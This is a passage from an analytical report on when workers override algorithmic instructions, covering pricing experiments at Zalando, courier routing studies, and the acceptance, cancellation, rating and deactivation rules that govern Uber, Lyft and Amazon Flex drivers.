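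Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show mathematically that following only some of an algorithm's recommendations, even with rare departures, can lead to far worse results than either following them all or keeping to the old routine. This can happen because the algorithm may plan a sequence of steps on the assumption that someone will carry out all of them. Suppose software sends a courier over a bridge early to finish the far bank before traffic builds up. If the courier crosses as instructed but comes back at noon for a familiar customer, they may have to cross twice more, in a queue that both the software's plan and their usual round would have avoided. The researchers propose designing recommendations around likely departures, much as Alibaba did with its boxes.

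People may also override software because it is designed for a different goal from theirs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a large Asian ride-hailing platform that recommended where drivers should wait in order to make the whole system more efficient. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it contradicted their own experience of that place and hour, or if other drivers were doing something else. A driver who stays put may be right about the next fare and still leave passengers across town without a car. A similar conflict may explain why Amazon warehouse managers overrode or dodged software that moves staff out of overstaffed areas, as reported in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

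### What happens when a firm blocks the override

Most of this evidence compares people who override with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, ran a more direct test by blocking overrides at random. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow trends in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a deeper discount. Their prices accounted for about 7% of daily price observations and 15% of revenue. The managers may know that a style is going out of fashion before this appears in the sales data, but they always set the same discount in every country, however much demand varies between them.

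Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, first tested the overrides that looked least promising. They used Zalando's forecasting tools to predict the profit margin under the algorithm's price and under the manager's, ranked the managers' proposals by how the two compared, and took the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days the company silently blocked the managers' discounts on a random part of this group. Prices rose by about 30%, sales fell by 65%, and profit rose by 237%. The direction of the effect on profit is clear enough, but the percentage is hard to interpret because the managers' prices were losing money on one half of the products in the sample.

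The second experiment extended the blocking to all overrides, good and bad, across about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Where managers had approved a discount, blocking it cut revenue by 38% but did not significantly change profit. Profit fell by about 32% when the blocked override ranked in the better half and rose by about 10% when it ranked in the worse half, though the latter estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

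Banning all overrides would have blocked valuable ones, and allowing all of them would have let through some expensive ones. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which gave them access that outsiders rarely get. Two weeks is a short trial for fashion, however, because managers often discount to clear excess stock. Blocking a discount can protect margin during the trial but may leave the company with unsold boots in spring.

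In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency a list of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm. The algorithm replaced the managers' judgement entirely, so the experiment tested more than overrides, but it shows that discretion can improve even a simple measure of speed. The researchers also randomly added suggested completion dates to some cases, which raised timely completion by about four percentage points, so time targets can evidently help people work, at least when they are suggestions.

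Choosing in advance which decisions people can override may not eliminate bad overrides. Imdahl describes a study of supply-chain planners in which a model automated more than 70% of orders and left the planners those they seemed most likely to improve. The planners adjusted 5.9% of the remaining orders, and 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

### What speed and profit leave out

Couriers seem to be among the workers whose own choices compare worst with an algorithm's. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used records of 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai to calculate the quickest order of stops on about 54,000 routes, and compared it with the order couriers followed. Couriers chose the calculated next stop only 47% of the time, and less than 30% of the time when they had 14 or more parcels left. They favoured nearby stops even when this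 lengthened the rest of the route. The predicted travel time for the couriers' order was on average 91% longer than for the quickest order, with a median of 54%.

But the researchers calculated those routes afterwards, so nobody had told the couriers to drive them. The researchers also didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to put a dozen stops in the best order than of what happens when someone rejects an instruction. For a driver choosing roads between two points, the gain from software looks much smaller. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a ban on a taxi-hailing app with built-in navigation to estimate that such guidance improved taxi drivers' trip speed by close to 3%.

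The quickest route on paper may be a bad one to drive. Experienced drivers take account of parking, narrow streets and slow traffic, as *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) points out, and this knowledge is hard to include in route-planning models. Amazon, whose delivery drivers frequently departed from the routes its software computed, ran a research contest to predict the order in which drivers made their stops. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) explains that the scoring rewarded matching the drivers' choices rather than shortening the distance. The organisers hoped for safer and more efficient routes. Of the 6,112 driven routes that *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes, they graded only 102 as low quality. They did not release the original computed routes, so outsiders can't tell how many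 of the drivers' changes were improvements.

The main studies use outcomes that a company or agency already records, and each leaves something out:

| Study | Main outcomes | What these could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Packing time, box switches | Damaged goods, strain on the packer |
| Kawaguchi | Revenue | Extra work for the person filling the machine |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Time that hires stayed | How well they worked, whom the firm turned away |
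| Huelden and colleagues | Prices, sales, revenue, profit | Cost of stock still unsold after the trial |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Cases completed on time | Quality of the enforcement decisions |
| Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul | Travel time | Crashes, parking, whether the customer was home |

Safety benefits are especially easy to miss because the harm they prevent is rare. Suppose a courier spends four extra minutes avoiding a dangerous junction, which lowers the chance of a crash by one in 10,000. If a crash costs $100,000, the detour prevents an expected loss of $10 and takes $2 of the courier's time at $30 an hour, so it is well worth making. Measured by speed alone, though, every such detour is a loss. A researcher who studied 1,000 of them would find 67 lost hours and, most likely, no visible difference in crashes.

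Fairness raises a similar difficulty. A supervisor who refuses to dismiss a warehouse worker whose rate dropped after an injury will lower the site's average output, even if the dismissal would have been unfair. Unusually, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) measured an effect on fairness. They found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in decisions people made with an algorithm's help than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

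The unmeasured effects of overrides can be harmful too. A courier may leave the route to speed, and a manager who hires against a test may be acting on prejudice. But because the data omit these effects, whether good or bad, a loss of speed or profit does not prove that an override was a mistake.

### What an override should cost

In many of these settings, workers could override the algorithm with little consequence to themselves. Shanghai's couriers could deliver in any order they liked, and the vending-machine workers were free to ignore the advice. When overriding is this easy, people do it for small reasons, including habit and convenience, which lowers the average quality of the overrides researchers observe. A modest deterrent could therefore improve that average by removing the trivial ones.

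In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who assigns housing to homeless people and has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of decisions. Using an override now means not having it later, so the caseworker should override only when the gain is at least the value of saving the override. In the simplest case, two decisions and one override remain. If the standing rule is right half the time, and an override gains 10 units of welfare on average when the rule is wrong, then saving the override for the final decision is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The caseworker should therefore use it now only for a gain of at least 5.

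If every gain in the model doubles, the threshold also doubles, so the caseworker overrides exactly as often. The override rate depends on how the gains are distributed. Caseworkers do better to save overrides when a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, and to use them early when the gains are similar. Records from homelessness services in St. Louis are partly consistent with the model. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places became available, and overrode more on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules might explain the timing.

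This kind of limit works in the model because the caseworker can see what the client stands to gain and cares about it. A driver weighs a deviation penalty only against their own gain, so the $65 cost of a detour in the earlier example would not stop a driver who can make $70 by padding a fare. Raising the penalty would eventually stop the padded fares, but it would also stop careful drivers from making more valuable detours. Removing it would let careful drivers make useful detours again, but it would also allow all the fare padding.

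Zalando's ranking comes closer to judging overrides by their quality, since it could block a poor discount and allow a good one. But it relies on the company's own forecasts, which may leave out whatever led the manager to intervene. A platform could judge detours in a similar way, using a photograph of the road or a report from another driver.

Overriding the algorithm should usually carry some penalty, because overrides take time, inconvenience other people and are often wrong. The harm comes from penalizing a detour around a flooded street as much as one that runs up the fare.

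## Penalties for declining and rerouting in ride-hailing

A ride-hailing driver can override the app by declining a trip, cancelling one after accepting it, leaving the suggested route or logging off. In 2015, a driver who declined too many trips could lose access to Uber or Lyft. Both companies now respond to refusals mostly by withholding rewards, so many drivers lose little or nothing by declining a trip. Cancelling and rerouting are riskier for the driver, partly because a passenger is already waiting or in the car.

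### Accepting trips blind

Early Uber drivers had to accept or decline a trip without knowing where it went or what it would pay. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied how this affected drivers by following five online forums for the nine months up to September 2015 and interviewing seven drivers. Uber typically required drivers to accept 80% or 90% of requests. It also capped cancellations (at 5% in San Francisco), so drivers could not safely accept every request and cancel the bad trips later.

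One driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained that he might drive 15 minutes to pick up someone going half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5, from which Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest. That left the driver with at most $3.20 before fuel. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that forum users may be more discontented than other drivers, so their study is more reliable on what the rules were than on how often they caused harm.

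Uber offered selected drivers a guaranteed hourly income, such as $22, if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip each hour, stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and kept a high rating. At that rate, a driver who met these conditions for five hours and earned $80 in fares would receive another $30 to reach the guaranteed $110. If ten requests came in during those hours, the driver could decline only one. Declining a second would forfeit the $30, even if that trip paid just $3.20.

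Even without the penalties, drivers would have had too little information to make these refusals well. One driver told Lee and colleagues that the app zoomed in so closely on the pick-up point that anyone new to the area would struggle to tell, in the seconds available, whether they wanted to go there. Drivers could judge the distance, and many declined distant requests. They were more willing to drive far when they understood why the app had chosen them. One had gone as far as 17 miles because so few other drivers were out.

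Lyft (2024) told Colorado's labour regulator that since 2022 its drivers have been able to preview the fare, drop-off point, and estimated time and distance. The preview helps drivers avoid trips that would lose money, but it also makes it easier to avoid whole neighbourhoods. Rosenblat and Stark accept that hiding the destination can prevent this sort of discrimination. Lyft's *State and Local Disclosures* bans refusals based on the passenger's destination in California, Minnesota, Texas and several other places. Since drivers can decline without giving a reason, the ban is probably hard to enforce against any single refusal.

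### What declining costs now

The strongest evidence that drivers can decline requests without serious consequences is that Uber no longer deactivates them for it. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation on the website of Minnesota's labour department, lists acceptance and cancellation rates among the things that do not lead to deactivation. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) also does not include low acceptance among the common reasons for losing an account. *Does Your Uber Acceptance Rate Really Matter?*, an article on The Rideshare Guy, a trade site for drivers, reports that the change followed a lawsuit. Ridesharing Driver, another trade site, reports that Uber may log drivers out after several missed requests in a row, but that they can log straight back in.

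Other platforms have kept harsher rules. DiDi's *Why do I need to maintain a high Acceptance Rate (AR)?*, a help page for Australian drivers, warns that declining or ignoring too many requests in a day may lead to a temporary suspension. DiDi advises drivers who can't keep accepting trips to go offline. Going offline protects their acceptance rate, but they also miss trips they would have wanted.

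In the United States, acceptance rates now affect drivers mainly through reward programmes. The table compares the rules in Uber (2026), Lyft's *Introducing Bigger, Better Rewards* (2025) and, for California, Lyft (2025).

| Programme | Acceptance rate | Cancellation rate | If a driver falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, most of the US | May count towards higher tiers, depending on the city | May count towards higher tiers, depending on the city | A lower tier, sometimes after a delay |
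| Uber in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon | At least 75% to keep a higher tier (60% in Denver) | At most 10% to keep a higher tier | The lowest tier, with a chance to regain the old one |
| Lyft, most of the US | One of four goals | One of four goals | No rewards, after seven days' grace |
| Lyft in California | Not a goal | One of three goals | No rewards, after seven days' grace |

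Uber's tiers are Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Under the newer terms, which cover most of the country, Gold drivers earn 5% more than Blue drivers on UberX and other ordinary trips, though in California the extra 5% starts at Platinum. Gold drivers also receive a higher proportion of exclusive requests, which the app sends to one driver at a time. Uber (2026) announced lower acceptance and cancellation requirements for Gold when it introduced these terms in February.

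Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates* explains that the acceptance rate covers a driver's last 100 exclusive requests. Letting one of these expire counts as a refusal, but declining a request on Trip Radar, which offers the same trip to several drivers, does not.

If a city sets the threshold for Gold at 70%, drivers there can decline 30 of every 100 exclusive requests and keep every reward. This allowance works like the caseworker's fixed budget of overrides in Pokharel and colleagues' model. A driver who has declined ten requests can refuse an alarming one without losing any rewards, but a driver who has already declined 30, perhaps to avoid short trips, may lose Gold by refusing it. If the second driver earns $800 a week in eligible fares at Blue rates, a week without Gold costs $40, plus any income lost from getting fewer exclusive requests.

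At $40, the driver would probably accept an unprofitable trip but still refuse a passenger who seemed dangerous. Deactivation was a much stronger deterrent, since even a 10% chance of losing an account worth $3,000 is an expected loss of $300. Many refusals on Uber have therefore become usable by the definition used here.

Some drivers will use up their allowed refusals sooner than others, however. The women in Lee and colleagues' study who would not pick up men without profile pictures at night had a reason to decline that most male drivers did not share. Under a threshold, declining these riders leaves a driver with fewer refusals for bad fares.

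### Rewards that work like penalties

A driver who earns $105 with Gold status and $100 without it loses $5 by falling below the required acceptance rate. If Uber instead paid everyone $105 and deducted $5 from drivers with low acceptance rates, the driver would face the same choice. Loss aversion might make the deduction feel worse, but a driver used to Gold pay may well see its removal as a loss too.

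Priority for trips is closer to a true penalty. Passengers are scarce on a quiet evening, and a request offered exclusively to a Gold driver is unavailable to a Blue driver unless the Gold driver declines it. Blue drivers may therefore earn less than they would without the programme. Diamond drivers also go to the front of the queue at participating airports, which presumably lengthens the wait for other drivers.

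For *Visible hands*, Maffie (2023) interviewed 40 people and surveyed 210 ride-hail drivers to learn how platforms keep drivers from leaving for a competitor. He found that platforms use game-like rewards to adjust each driver's exposure to market risk, protecting compliant drivers. A driver who often declines rides has less protection if demand falls. The rewards also make an account worth more relative to the next best job, so a driver with high status has more to lose from any override that could lead to deactivation.

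Some rewards are worth far more than 5% of a fare. Platinum and Diamond drivers with 2,000 lifetime trips can get full tuition coverage for an online degree at Arizona State University, or pass the benefit to a relative. If the driver drops to Gold while the student is partway through the degree, Uber allows a three-month grace period. If declining a trip puts the driver's tier at risk, it could cost the family much more than an evening's earnings.

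Outside California, Lyft drivers with high acceptance rates earn up to three points per dollar instead of one, and can eventually exchange the points for cash or gift cards. In California, acceptance earns no extra points, and older Uber terms for the state also set no minimum acceptance rate. The companies can evidently run a reward programme there without rewarding acceptance.

In Australia and New Zealand, Uber has let drivers with Gold status or above see a trip's duration and direction before accepting it, but only if they kept an acceptance rate of at least 85%. A driver who declined 20 of every 100 requests lost the information that would have helped them decide which ones to decline. This kind of reward seems worse than a small bonus because it affects both how well drivers choose trips and how much they earn.

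Like penalties, rewards tied to acceptance put pressure on drivers to accept trips, though usually less. Their main advantage is that a driver who loses them can keep working and may be able to earn them back. Uber defends rewarding acceptance by arguing that refusals make passengers wait longer and other drivers travel further to pick them up.

### Cancelling and rerouting

A driver often learns more about a trip after accepting it. The passenger may be drunk, or five people may be waiting for a car with four seat belts. Lyft warned in *Ratings and cancellations* (2019) that cancelling 15 or more of the last 100 accepted rides could put an account at risk, not counting cancellations for passengers who failed to appear. It accepted safety reasons, including a passenger who made the driver uncomfortable, and asked drivers to report these cases to its support team for review. If the team responded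 reliably, this would reduce the chance that a safety cancellation counted against the driver.

Uber makes a similar allowance. A footnote to its explanation of the two rates excludes trips cancelled for safety reasons from "the cancellation fee calculation", which probably means the cancellation rate, since that is the page's subject. The explanation has no such exemption for declined requests. A driver who senses danger when a request appears may therefore protect their rates better by accepting it and then cancelling. But this keeps the passenger waiting, and it is risky because Uber treats accepting trips without intending to complete them as fraud.

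Uber's Colorado policy also lists deliberately increasing the time or distance of a trip as fraud that may lead to deactivation. The rule is clearly meant to stop drivers from taking detours to raise the fare, as some do. But a driver who takes a longer road to avoid a flooded one also increases the distance deliberately. Elsewhere in the policy, Uber refers to "improperly" increasing it, which suggests that a detour for a good reason should be allowed. Enriquez's account of strikes for leaving the route draws on drivers for several apps, so it may not describe Uber's practice.

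If Uber deactivates a driver in Colorado, the driver has 30 days to appeal and can submit dashcam video, police reports and other evidence. This protects drivers who have a camera, and a photograph of a flooded street would presumably help their case. Uber normally answers within 14 days of the appeal, so a driver who earns $700 a week could lose $1,400 before winning, unless the company makes up the lost income.

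If a driver takes a smaller detour and the fare doesn't change, the extra minutes are unpaid. If the passenger gets a refund, Uber may also revoke the reward points the driver earned for the trip.

### The passenger as supervisor

A passenger can give a driver a low rating for leaving the route. Uber can remove drivers whose average rating falls below a minimum that varies by city. Under its older American terms, a driver needs an average of 4.85 out of five to reach a higher tier and 4.75 to keep it. Drivers in Lee and colleagues' study worried about losing their jobs when their rating fell below 4.7.

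One angry passenger now lowers a driver's average less than before, because Uber averages the last 500 ratings in the United States instead of about 100. Falling from 4.85 to below 4.75 used to take three one-star ratings in place of five-star ones, and now takes 13. The disadvantage is that a bad rating takes five times as long to drop out of the average.

In *The Perils of Laundering Control through Customers*, Maffie (2022) used a sample of 486 Uber and Lyft drivers to examine how the five-star system gives passengers power over drivers. He describes the companies as "laundering control through customers", and argues that this enables passengers to abuse drivers in several ways. For example, a driver who is asked to speed to the airport has to weigh the danger against the risk of a low rating. The driver can feel pressure to speed even if the company has no rule that rewards it.

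Refusing becomes harder as a trip goes on. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman found that platform workers had the most room to resist customers and their ratings before the job began, when customers knew little about them and couldn't yet rate them (Kellogg Insight). Some drivers cancelled on passengers they expected to rate them poorly. When a driver has to decide whether to leave the route, the passenger is already in the car and can rate the result.

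The platforms have responded by discarding some unfair ratings. Fortune (2018) reported that Lyft would drop the lowest rating in every 100 rides, ask passengers to explain anything below five stars, and ignore complaints about matters such as traffic or weather. Uber tells Danish drivers that it excludes ratings of four stars or below if the reason was outside their control, such as a bad GPS route.

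That exemption helps a driver who follows the app into a traffic jam. It may not help a driver who arrives late after leaving the app's route to avoid a dangerous junction, because the driver chose to leave it. Uber may have unintentionally made drivers less likely to be penalized for a mistake if they were following the app. The doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment often gained similar protection by following the AI's advice.

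Uber's newer programme counts a driving score, based on a driver's last 50 trips, alongside acceptance. The company says this score rewards safe driving, but it covers only accepted trips, so it gives drivers no credit for declining a dangerous one.

### Small choices and the feeling of control

Many drivers feel less controlled than these penalties might suggest. Cameron, a Wharton School professor, spent seven years studying ride-hail work, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*. She found that drivers gain a sense of autonomy from small decisions about when, where and how to work. She told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times.

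Cameron distinguishes drivers who generally follow the app's nudges, hoping to benefit, from those who try to manipulate it. The second group might switch the app on and off, or decline several rides in a row to try to push up surge prices. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful and put effort into work that served the company. Cameron says most people who do this work enjoy it or prefer it to their alternatives, and she describes the choices they make as small but "very real".

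She is right that the choices are real. A driver who is comfortably above the threshold can decline a poorly paid trip, saving time and losing nothing. The override is therefore usable, even though the company also benefits when the driver stays online. An account in which drivers simply obey would leave out much of what they do all day.

But a driver can have dozens of usable overrides in a shift and still lack one when it matters most. Drivers can choose between two busy districts without penalty, but they may be penalized for leaving the prescribed route with an impatient passenger in the car. Cameron herself argues that the experience of choice can mask deeper problems with the work, which she calls a "good bad job". We can therefore infer from drivers' feeling of autonomy that they probably have some usable overrides, but not which ones.

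Other researchers heard more frustration from drivers. In *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021) studied how Uber drivers saw their work and interviewed the company's executives and engineers. They found tensions over how drivers did the work, what they earned and whether they belonged to the organisation. An earlier article by members of the team, reposted by Awesome Capital (2019), drew on interviews with 34 drivers in New York and London and more than 1,000 forum posts. Drivers consistently complained about constant surveillance.

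These findings are compatible with Cameron's, since a driver can both enjoy outwitting an app and resent being watched by it. Qualitative studies like these can't establish which feeling is more common. Studies of working drivers also tend to miss those who found the conditions intolerable and left. Rosenblat and Stark cite Uber figures showing that only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later, though some of the others may have found a better job.

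One driver in Lee and colleagues' study also drove a taxi, and his taxi dispatch system let him see all the waiting requests and choose among them. He preferred it to Uber and Lyft, where he could no longer use the strategies he had developed for finding good trips. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other drivers may have had little desire for more control because flexible hours made up for its absence, or because they had never experienced an alternative.

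### The refusals nobody counted

The interviews and forum posts show that drivers sometimes declined trips for good reasons and worried about the consequences, but not how often drivers had good reason to decline and decided not to. A platform's records don't show this either, because a trip accepted despite a driver's fears looks the same as any other accepted trip. Crashes and assaults would reveal only a few of these cases, since most trips that a driver is right to worry about still end safely.

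A platform could estimate the number by varying its acceptance threshold at random among drivers in the same city, much as Zalando blocked its managers' discounts at random. If drivers with a threshold of 50% declined more trips than those with a threshold of 80%, the difference would show how many refusals the stricter rule had prevented. Some drivers would have refused trips to avoid short fares. To separate these refusals from those for safety, researchers would have to ask the drivers for their reasons and keep the answers from the company.

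Comparing California with other states would be easier, because Lyft already leaves acceptance out of its goals in California, but the results would be harder to interpret. Pay rules, traffic and passengers differ between states, and any of these could affect how often drivers decline. The comparison would also leave out rerouting. To study that, researchers would need to know what the driver saw on the road.

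## Route, deadline and reliability scores in delivery work

A parcel driver has no passenger to complain about the route, and the customer sees only whether and when the parcel arrives. Delivery platforms score drivers on much the same things, so a detour tends to count against the driver only if it makes a delivery late.

### How a Flex driver's standing falls

Drivers for Amazon Flex book blocks of work, typically lasting two to five hours, in which they collect parcels or groceries and deliver them in their own cars. Amazon gives each driver one of four standings: Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. According to Amazon Flex (2024), in guidance that the company updated in May 2026, most drivers have one of the top two. The standing reflects a driver's recent record in five areas:

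- Arrival and pick-up: turning up on time for a block, or cancelling it at least 45 minutes before it starts. (For blocks booked later than that, drivers have five minutes to change their minds.)
- Delivery: completing every delivery on time, with the customer actually receiving the item.
- Returns: taking undelivered parcels back by the end of the block or by 10 a.m. the next day.
- Terms of service: for example, not using bots, and giving the true reason why a parcel was undeliverable.
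- Customer service: checking delivery notes, handling parcels with care and behaving professionally.

Suppose freezing rain starts half an hour before a delivery block. The driver has missed the cancellation deadline, and the guidance lists no exception for weather, so staying home may lower the driver's standing. Starting the route and giving up halfway could lower it further, because undelivered parcels also count against the driver.

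Drivers with a higher standing earn more points in Amazon's rewards programme. Amazon's guidance does not explain how much each area counts or how far a standing has to fall before Amazon closes the account. A driver whose standing is Fair has to guess how much one more late parcel would raise the chance of deactivation, and a driver who needs the income will probably assume a large increase.

### The route is looser than the deadline

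Amazon Flex's *Deactivation Policy* (2025) lists 19 standards that drivers must meet to keep their accounts. None mentions following the suggested route, although a general duty to follow "operational procedures" might cover it.

Drivers who departed from the route in 2019 seem to have avoided penalties. *Delivery Gig Worker Interviews on Automation at Work* (Enriquez, 2021) contains 39 interviews from that year, 20 of them with people who worked for Amazon. One new Flex driver had two grocery deliveries close to home at the start of the route and wanted to do them last. The app warned that this was out of order, reminded the driver to keep to the delivery times, and then gave directions. Another driver avoided the shorter way, a highway that was jammed every day between four and six. A third switched to Google Maps or Waze when Amazon's navigation led up dirt tracks or to locked gates, and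 ignored its prompts to turn around. None of the three mentioned a penalty.

This is more encouraging than Enriquez's hazardous-street scenario, in which the driver expects a strike for leaving the route. Three drivers' accounts can't establish what Amazon did everywhere, and the practice may have changed since. But if Flex works as they described, the large expected penalty in the earlier detour example would apply only when the detour made deliveries late.

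The number of deliveries a detour makes late depends on when the driver takes it. If a driver has a block of 35 stops with one parcel each, a ten-minute detour around a dangerous road before the sixth stop delays the remaining 30 deliveries by ten minutes. If four of those parcels were due with less than ten minutes to spare, all four will be late. The same detour before the last stop can make only one parcel late. Software that counts late parcels would therefore rate the early detour at least four times as bad, even if the road was just as dangerous.

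Drivers with time to spare can absorb the delay from a detour. One interviewee usually finished three-hour blocks 15 to 30 minutes early, but had overrun five-hour blocks by as much as an hour before giving them up. On a short block, this driver would usually have had time for the ten-minute detour and paid only for the extra fuel. On a long one, the detour would have added to an existing delay. An experienced driver who knows how to sort parcels and choose blocks therefore has more chances to override the route without finishing late than a beginner, even though the beginner may be just as good at spotting a flooded road.

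Station staff can also help. According to another interviewee, a driver who hit a problem while loading would have a late start recorded unless the staff cleared it up before the driver left. This kind of reversal is easy because the staff can see the queue or the missing parcel for themselves.

### On time and within the law

The deactivation policy that Amazon filed with Colorado's labour department contains the same 19 standards. One requires drivers to deliver on time, and another requires them to comply with health, safety and traffic law. The list doesn't cover what a driver should do when delivering the last parcel on time would require speeding.

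A delivery standard is no defence to a speeding ticket, so there is little legal doubt that a driver should keep to the limit. But the app automatically records a late parcel, while keeping to the limit leaves no record. Amazon's guidance on standings doesn't include safe driving in any of its five areas. A driver who obeys the law may therefore end up with a worse record than one who speeds and isn't caught.

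Amazon did settle a similar conflict in the same list. Drivers must follow customers' reasonable instructions unless those instructions conflict with health, safety or other laws. If a customer asks a driver to put a parcel over a fence with a warning sign, the driver can refuse and cite the policy. The list has no such exception for deadlines. Amazon could easily add one, but it would protect drivers only if Amazon also removed the resulting late deliveries from their records.

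Amazon's policy requires drivers to notify the company immediately of anything that impairs their ability to deliver "in a safe and reasonable manner", which would include a flooded road. But the policy does not specify what Amazon does with the report, and time spent making one can delay as many parcels as the same time spent on a longer route. One driver in the 2019 interviews called support about five times before reaching somebody who could help.

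Amazon's Colorado policy allows it to deactivate a driver for failing to meet any of the standards, so under its terms a single late parcel could be enough. The policy doesn't set out an appeals procedure, whereas Uber's Colorado policy gives drivers 30 days to appeal and lists evidence they can send. Colorado has its own rules on deactivation, and drivers there may have rights that Amazon's list leaves out.

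### Automation by omission

A depot manager could settle most of these conflicts by telling the driver to take a longer route and promising to excuse the late parcels. Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) argue in *The Ghost of Middle Management* that gig platforms removed this manager without replacing most of what the manager did, a technique they call "automation by omission".

They divide a middle manager's work into routine tasks, such as allocating shifts and checking output, and "situated" management, which is judging what to do when circumstances don't fit the plan. They argue that platforms automated much of the routine work but left the judgement to the driver, who gets no pay or authority for it. The driver has to work out which blocks are worth taking, how to load the car, and how to prove a delivery in a place with no phone signal.

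Vertesi and Enriquez trace this to the 1990s, when many American companies cut their layers of middle managers and expected the remaining staff to improvise. An employee there who broke a rule to benefit the firm could be seen as showing good judgement. Gig platforms depend on the same improvisation but score their drivers like factory workers. Drivers therefore have to both follow the rules and depart from them to get the job done, and may face a penalty for either.

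In one example, a driver goes around a washed-out bridge. The detour serves Amazon because the parcel arrives, but the driver could still be penalized for missing a cut-off or not following the app. If the driver instead follows the app's directions to the river, the delivery fails, and failed deliveries also count against the driver.

In the earlier formula, obeying the app had no effect on the driver's record, so any penalty was a reason not to deviate. If obeying also damages the record, avoiding that damage is part of the gain from deviating, so the detour around the bridge may be worth taking despite a stiff penalty. The driver is still worse off than if the bridge were standing, and is penalized for a problem that neither the driver nor the app caused.

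The evidence for the theory is limited. Vertesi and Enriquez drew on 40 interviews from 2019 with drivers for Flex, Uber and Lyft, and describe the quotations as illustrative. (The public version has 39 interviews because Enriquez dropped one with inconsistent answers.) In the quotations, drivers improvise in many ways and note that emails or "tips" from the company counted as marks against them. But the quotations don't show how often drivers received penalties for improvising well.

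One of the drivers interviewed worked for a courier company that delivered Amazon's parcels in vans, and so had a dispatcher. When the van headed far outside its usual area, the dispatcher phoned to ask why, and the driver explained that the parcel was on the day's list. The dispatcher warned that leaving the set route "could really hurt you", but let the driver finish the delivery and promised to tell Amazon about the mistake. The tracking was as close as on Flex and the threat sounds worse, but the dispatcher asked for the driver's reason while it could still affect the outcome.

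The public interviews offer little support for Enriquez's claim that most workers in similar conditions lose their jobs for disobeying the software. In 11 of the 20 Amazon interviews, nobody had lost the work for disobeying the app. One person had left because of sciatica and bad knees, another had moved to another delivery job, and most of the rest were still driving.

Still, these interviews were a poor source of evidence on dismissals. Enriquez set out to interview current workers, which excludes most of those who had lost the work, and her questions didn't ask about penalties. *Publishing publicly available interview data* (Enriquez, 2024) explains that she also collected other material to corroborate the interviews but chose not to publish it. The claim may rest on that material, but without figures it is better treated as a hypothesis.

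Drivers hear similar claims from one another. One interviewee, three weeks into the job, had read in Facebook groups that Amazon would deactivate accounts "at the drop of a dime" and without explanation. That driver had another career and dismissed the warning, but doing so is harder for anyone who depends on the account.

### Dismissal by email

Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes what happened to some drivers who lost their accounts. Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Arlington, Texas, noticed a nail in her tyre in the middle of a delivery route. Amazon wouldn't collect the parcels and asked her to bring them back to the station. She was afraid the tyre would go flat on the way, but she drove there to protect her standing, and explained what had happened. Her standing still fell from Great to At Risk for abandoning the route, even though Amazon had asked her to return,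 and took several weeks to recover.

Stephen Normandin had delivered in Phoenix for almost four years, with excellent ratings, when Amazon began sending him to apartment complexes before dawn. The gates were locked and the offices closed. He phoned the customers, who didn't answer, and then driver support, which couldn't reach them either. Another time, a parcel locker wouldn't open. He spent 30 minutes on the phone with support and returned the parcels as instructed, but his rating fell sharply. The rating took six weeks to recover, although he says support had promised to correct it.

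Both drivers lost their accounts in early October 2020. The email to Normandin said that his standing had fallen below an acceptable level. The email to Lira accused her of an unspecified violation of the terms of service, one day after another email had told her that her standing was great. A good standing evidently gave drivers some protection against deactivation for low standing but none against deactivation for an alleged violation.

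Amazon gave them ten days to appeal. Over the next three and a half weeks, it sent them replies, signed with different first names, promising to look into their cases. Both got their final refusal on October 28, signed with the same name. In Normandin's refusal, Amazon acknowledged that drivers have difficult days but didn't address the locked gates or the broken locker. Amazon paid drivers nothing during an appeal. Lira had been clearing about $80 for a four-hour route, so someone doing four routes a week would have lost nearly $1,200 while waiting. Drivers could go to arbitration for $200, but few thought it worth the money.

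People familiar with the system told Bloomberg that software probably wrote the first few replies, and that the managers who got involved usually reviewed cases hastily because they had their own performance standards to meet. A former employee at a support centre said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. "Millions" is probably too high, since about four million people had downloaded the app worldwide and many of them can't have been driving regularly. Even so, a few dozen workers could not have looked closely at many cases.

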